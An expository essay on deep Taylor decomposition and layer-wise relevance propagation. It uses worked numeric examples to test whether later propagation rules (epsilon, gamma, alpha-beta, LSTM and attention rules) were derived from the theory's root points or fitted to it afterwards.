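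A well-chosen image would not supply the missing roots either. In the building example, a neuron that responds to trees has the same output with or without the building, so the image without the building is not a root for that neuron. A direct comparison of the two images would give the neuron no credit, whereas deep Taylor decomposition looks for a different root and passes on whatever relevance the neuron has received.

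Recent work that builds on deep Taylor decomposition still leaves the choice of root point to the designer. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* lists it as one of the framework's two core design choices, and *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* uses an adjustable parameter between 0 and 1 to place its reference points. Higgs and colleagues classify LRP as a method with an implicit reference, unlike methods that let the user choose one. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report the reference they used. For integrated gradients, that can mean showing a single image, but for deep Taylor decomposition it would mean describing a separate root for every active neuron.

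## Were later rules derived from the theory or fitted to it?

Deep Taylor decomposition leaves the choice of root point open, so it matters whether researchers derived a new rule from the theory or found a root point for a formula that already worked. A derivation found afterwards can still be correct, but in that case the theory did not predict the formula's success.

Publication dates give some evidence of whether the rules or the theory came first. Bach and colleagues published LRP in July 2015, and Montavon and colleagues posted the deep Taylor paper that December. In 2019, Montavon and four colleagues added the gamma rule in an overview of LRP and gave root points to older rules. Samek and colleagues repeat the overview's list of rules in a later chapter, with each rule's source and whether it has a deep Taylor derivation.

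| Rule | Formula | Taylor derivation |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | LRP paper, 2015 | Without the bias (z-rule), 2015; with it, 2019 |
| Epsilon | LRP paper, 2015 | Overview, 2019 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | LRP paper, 2015 | None |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 (z-plus) | LRP paper, 2015, as one possible setting | Deep Taylor paper, 2015 |
| w-squared | Deep Taylor paper, 2015 | Same paper |
| Bounded-input | Deep Taylor paper, 2015 | Same paper |
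| Gamma | Overview, 2019 | Same overview |
| Flat (an even split) | 2019 | None |

### Rules that came from the theory

The bounded-input rule is the most likely to have been derived from the theory. Its formula contains the limits l_i and h_i, which would be hard to guess but follow directly from the search for a permissible root.

Programmers can also use the derivation to handle an unfamiliar encoding. Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, a coding guide last updated in 2019, applies the rule to the image classifier VGG-16. The network takes colour values that have had a mean subtracted and been divided by a standard deviation, so the limits for red change from 0 and 1 to −2.12 and 2.25. The code uses these new limits in the formula.

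The w-squared rule is less clearly new, since older methods had already ranked inputs by their absolute weights. The z-plus rule was already available as a setting of the alpha-beta formula, but the original LRP experiments on a large image classifier used α = 2. The theory therefore led to a setting that was not used in those experiments.

Later experience with that setting was mixed. Samek and colleagues write that it tends to give heatmaps with "somewhat too low selectivity" on a typical image classifier. They also report that it worked very well for deciding which parts of a network to remove, and on the relation network used for CLEVR-XAI.

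### Roots for the epsilon and gamma rules

To derive the epsilon rule, the 2019 overview expands a neuron at a scaled-down copy of its input:

x̃ = δ x, with δ = ε / (x_j + ε)

Here x_j is the neuron's output. Each input differs from this point by (1 − δ) x_i. Multiplying that difference by the weight and by the relevance model's constant factor, R_j / x_j, gives

R_ij = x_i w_ij / (x_j + ε) · R_j

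which is the epsilon rule for an active neuron. As ε shrinks to zero, the point moves to the origin and the formula becomes LRP-0.

This point is generally not a root. The example neuron from earlier sections has inputs (2, 1, 1), weights (1, −1, 0.5) and bias −0.5, and its output and relevance are both 1. With ε = 1, the expansion point is (1, 0.5, 0.5), where the neuron still outputs 0.25. The inputs receive 1, −0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 0.75. The epsilon rule thus absorbs relevance equal to the neuron's output at the expansion point.

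The derivation requires the neuron to be active at that point or on its hinge. With a negative bias, this holds only if ε is at least as large as the absolute value of the bias. At ε = 0.5, the example neuron's expansion point lies exactly on the hinge, and the epsilon rule gives the same shares as the z-rule. At ε = 0.1, the neuron is inactive at the expansion point, and the inputs' shares add up to 1.364. The derivation therefore does not cover the very small ε that programmers add just to avoid dividing by zero, unless the bias is equally small.

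The gamma rule increases the influence of positive weights:

R_ij = x_i (w_ij + γ pos(w_ij)) / Σ_i' x_i' (w_i'j + γ pos(w_i'j)) · R_j

The corresponding search direction is v_i = x_i (1 + γ) for inputs with positive weights and v_i = x_i for the other inputs. With γ = 1, the example neuron has v = (4, 1, 2). The products v_i w_i are 4, −1 and 1, so the shares are 1, −0.25 and 0.25, and the root is (1, 0.75, 0.5).

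If the bias is zero or negative, the gamma rule always has a root with no negative coordinates. Along the search direction, the exciting inputs reach zero no later than the inhibiting ones. The neuron cannot be active once its exciting inputs are zero, so the path must have reached the hinge by then.

The published formula also includes the bias in the denominator. For the example neuron, this changes the shares to 1.143, −0.286 and 0.286, which add up to more than the neuron's relevance. The formula therefore matches its root exactly only when the bias is zero.

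The dates do not show whether the gamma rule was derived from its root. The overview presents the formula before the theory, but the two may have been found in a different order.

### A root for a rule without a derivation

For the example neuron, the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also corresponds to a permissible root, although Montavon and colleagues treated it as a heuristic and Samek and colleagues list it as having no deep Taylor derivation. Without the bias, the rule gives the exciting inputs 2 units of relevance, divided in proportion to their contributions, and gives the inhibiting input −1.

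| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Root | Distance to root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 1.176 | −0.471 | 0.294 | (0.824, 0.529, 0.412) | 1.397 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 | (1, 0.75, 0.5) | 1.146 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 1.6 | −1 | 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0.2) | 2.049 |

This is unsurprising because almost any set of shares that adds up to 1 has a root. A stricter test requires a root with no negative coordinates. Samek and colleagues use this test to justify LRP-0, epsilon and gamma in layers that receive ReLU outputs. The α = 2 rule passes it for this input.

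It does not pass for every input. The root has no negative coordinates only if the neuron's output is at most half its total excitation and no larger than its total inhibition. With the input (2, 0.5, 0), the output is still 1, but the total inhibition is only 0.5. The shares become 2, −1 and 0, and the root is (0, −0.5, 0), which no layer of ReLU neurons could produce. If a neuron has no inhibiting inputs, nothing offsets the 2 units of positive relevance, and the rule does not conserve relevance.

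The theory can therefore separate the two rules, because the gamma rule's root is permissible for every input when the bias is non-positive, while the α = 2 rule's root is permissible only for some. But this distinction depends on requiring the root to be permissible for every input. If one input were enough, both rules would be justified.

### Different rules for different layers

In 2015, Montavon and colleagues concluded that every hidden layer should use the z-plus rule. The 2019 overview instead combines several rules. For VGG-16, Montavon uses LRP-0 in the top layers, the epsilon rule in the middle layers, the gamma rule in the lower layers, and the bounded-input rule for the pixels.

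Samek and colleagues give reasons for this kind of arrangement. LRP-0 follows the gradient closely, which suits the simple function computed by the top layers but makes heatmaps noisy when the rule is used in lower layers. The epsilon rule reduces this noise. The gamma rule favours positive contributions, which suits the lower convolutional layers, where the effect of a single pixel is hard to determine.

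They also explain these effects by the position of the expansion point. The epsilon and gamma rules use points closer to the input than the origin is, which they argue gives the explanation a better context.

Distance alone cannot justify the arrangement. Increasing ε always moves the expansion point closer to the input, but it also leaves more relevance undistributed, and by the time the point almost reaches the input, almost all of it is undistributed. For the example neuron, the z-plus root is closer to the input than the gamma root, at 0.894 compared with 1.146 for γ = 1. A preference for nearby roots would therefore favour z-plus over gamma in the lower layers, where the recipe uses gamma.

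The theory does not supply the parameter values either. Montavon sets γ to 0.25 for VGG-16 and to 0.1 for a small digit classifier. In both networks, ε is a fraction of the typical size of the neurons' pre-activations, 0.25 in one and 0.1 in the other. Deep Taylor decomposition was originally supposed to replace such hand-chosen parameters with definite values.

The recipe also allows pixels to have negative relevance, which the 2015 definition of a consistent heatmap ruled out. In a photograph of a castle, the heatmap marks the castle's outline as evidence for the class, and a traffic sign and a roof on the left as evidence against it, which is useful information.

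For a new ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest starting with z-plus in every hidden layer, partly because it has no parameters to set. If an objective measure of explanation quality is available, they recommend trying combinations of rules and parameters and selecting the one that scores best. The choice among the candidates the theory provides is then based on measurement.

### Rules for multiplication

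The chronology is clearer for LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. These networks multiply a signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal passes through. Samek and colleagues describe three rules for dividing the product's relevance between the signal and the gate. LRP-all (2017) gives all of it to the signal, LRP-prop (2017) divides it in proportion to the two values, and LRP-half (2019) gives half to each.

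In experiments on artificial tasks and language data, LRP-all clearly outperformed the other two rules on standard LSTMs. The deep Taylor derivation of LRP-all appeared in 2019, two years after the rule itself. It uses the nearest root, where the signal is zero and the gate keeps its value.

Although the derivation came later, one could have used the theory to choose the rule in advance. The gate is a sigmoid, which never reaches zero, so the product is zero only where the signal is zero. At those points, changing the gate does not change the product. Every possible root therefore gives the gate no relevance, making this one of the few cases in which the details of the root search hardly matter.

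### From root points to the actual input

Other components have no root for the original method to expand at. One is the softmax function in a transformer's attention layers, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so none of its outputs can be zero.

One way to avoid this is to calculate the slopes at the actual input and treat whatever they do not account for as a constant. Binder and co-authors had used part of this approach in 2016 for normalization layers that divide a neuron's value by a quantity that grows with its neighbours' values. A natural reference point sets the neighbours to zero, but the slopes with respect to the neighbours are also zero there, so Binder and co-authors used the slopes at the actual input.

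*AttnLRP* applied the idea to transformers in 2024. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, restate its softmax rule as

R_i = x_i (R'_i − s_i Σ_j R'_j)

where x_i is a score, s_i is the resulting weight and R'_i is that weight's relevance. The formula is the softmax's slope at the actual input multiplied by the score, with each output's relevance divided by its value.

Suppose the scores are 2 and 0, which produce weights of 0.881 and 0.119, and the relevances of those weights are 1 and 0. The rule gives 0.238 to the first score, nothing to the second, and the remaining 0.762 to the constant. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged but changes the scores' relevances to 1.430 and −1.192. The rule has the same problem as gradient times input in the constant-shift test because it measures each score from zero, which has no special meaning for a softmax.

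Attention layers also multiply their weights by other values. According to Lee and Millan Arias, AttnLRP's rule for this product assigns half the relevance to each factor. For the product 0.5 × 4 = 2, each factor's slope times its value is 2, so the two terms add up to 4 and a constant of −2 is needed to bring the total back to 2. If both terms are halved, they add up to 2 without a constant.

They report that AttnLRP derived both rules from deep Taylor decomposition. But an attention weight, like an LSTM gate, can never be zero, so under the root argument for LRP-all, the other factor would receive all the relevance. The same framework therefore supports different divisions of relevance for two very similar multiplications, depending on whether one expands at a root or at the actual input.

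### What happens to the constant?

*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) makes the constant part of the general formula:

f_j(x) = Σ_i J_ji x_i + b̃_j

Here J_ji is the slope of output j with respect to input i at the reference point, and b̃_j contains everything else, including any approximation error. The two core design choices are the reference point and how to handle b̃_j.

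The method separates the contributions of different sensors, such as a car's camera and radar. It runs the network on the complete input and records each activation's ratio of output to input. It then replaces each activation with multiplication by its ratio, and treats the variance in layer normalization as a constant. The camera, radar and bias contributions can then pass through the network separately and still add up to the network's actual output.

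Some earlier methods spread the constant evenly over the inputs of a normalization layer, while others excluded it from the relevance they passed down.

For a single ReLU neuron, choosing a root amounts to dividing the bias among the inputs. The relevance of input i is w_i x_i − w_i x̃_i, and because the root lies on the hinge, the terms −w_i x̃_i add up to the bias. The example neuron's inputs contribute 2, −1 and 0.5, and the table shows three ways of dividing its bias of −0.5 among them.

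| Division of the bias | Amounts added | Resulting relevance | Implied root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | −0.167, −0.167, −0.167 | 1.833, −1.167, 0.333 | (0.167, −0.167, 0.333) |
| In proportion to contributions (z-rule) | −0.667, 0.333, −0.167 | 1.333, −0.667, 0.333 | (0.667, 0.333, 0.333) |
| According to the z-plus root | −1.2, 1, −0.3 | 0.8, 0, 0.2 | (1.2, 1, 0.6) |

The original theory gives a reason to reject the even division here. That division implies a root at which the second input is negative, which is impossible if the input comes from a ReLU neuron. The same problem arises for any neuron with a negative bias and an inhibiting input. The objection does not apply to normalization layers in transformers, whose inputs can be negative.

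### How recent papers justify their rules

Recent work often cites deep Taylor decomposition but chooses rules for other reasons. Lee and Millan Arias built software that assigns a propagation rule to each basic operation, such as addition or multiplication, so it can explain many network designs without custom code. They cite both conservation and deep Taylor decomposition as foundations.

Lee and Millan Arias derive the epsilon rule from an expansion at the origin and add ε afterwards to avoid dividing by zero. In the 2019 overview, ε determines the expansion point, so the same formula has two derivations with different expansion points. Lee and Millan Arias also keep the bias in the denominator, although subtracting the function's value at the origin would remove it and give the z-rule.

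For additions, they suggest dividing relevance in proportion to absolute values, so that each term's share reflects the size of its contribution. In the sum 3 + (−1) = 2, the terms receive three quarters and one quarter of the relevance. For this sum, the rule also has a root, at 1.5 and −1.5, but they do not use it to justify the rule. They support the complete method with measurements, such as a faithfulness score of 1.77 on VGG, compared with 1.69 for a specialised implementation.

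*Hidden Monotonicity* rewrites a ReLU network as the difference between two networks with no negative weights and applies the epsilon rule to them with a tiny ε. In such networks, the z-rule and the z-plus rule are the same if inputs are non-negative and there are no biases. The paper motivates its combined heatmap by intuition, as evidence for the prediction minus evidence against it, and selects layers and other settings by their scores on 50 validation images.

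Measured performance may not settle the choice either, because the results on 566 test images were mixed. On VGG-16, the most relevant pixel lay on the object in 87% of the new method's heatmaps, compared with at most 68% for the gamma rule. But on one pixel-removal measure, where higher is better, the new method scored 1.473, below both random heatmaps (1.585) and the gamma rule (up to 2.255). On ResNet18, the gamma rule did better on both tests.

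*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice of rule open. Its five authors include Montavon and Müller, two developers of deep Taylor decomposition. The paper treats the shares of a neuron's relevance like conditional probabilities, except that they can be negative. Multiplying the shares along a path through the network gives the relevance of that path, and adding up the relevances of paths gives the relevance of any group of neurons.

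Xiong and colleagues mention deep Taylor decomposition as a mathematical justification for LRP, but their own framework does not need a root point. The user supplies the propagation rule, and the framework requires only that the unnormalized shares for each neuron have a positive sum. An even split would satisfy this condition.

Higgs and colleagues instead base the choice of rule on the question the user wants to answer, and argue that users should justify the rule for each layer. Although alpha-1 beta-0 did poorly in their forecasting test, they suggest that favouring positive contributions may help find what drove a heatwave or heavy rainfall.

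### A guide to design or a flexible justification?

Samek and colleagues defend the theory as a guide to design, arguing that root points reveal a rule's assumptions and let researchers adapt rules to particular layers, so the rules seem less arbitrary. The bounded-input rule supports this view. So does the LSTM gate, where the theory could have identified the best of three rules without an experiment. Root points can also reveal a bad assumption, such as that a ReLU neuron can take a negative value.

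The less favourable reading is that researchers adapt the framework to fit whatever works. When z-plus heatmaps were not selective enough, the developers chose other rules and associated them with other expansion points. They also dropped the requirements that heatmaps be positive and that the neuron's output be zero at the expansion point. Attention layers had no root, so later researchers expanded at the actual input. Each change may be reasonable, but if the requirements can change with the rule, a poor heatmap can't be evidence against the theory, only against the chosen expansion point.

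A stricter test of the theory would fix a criterion for choosing roots before measuring the resulting heatmaps. PatternAttribution came close, because its developers estimated each neuron's signal from data before testing the heatmaps. However, better signal estimates did not always produce better heatmaps.
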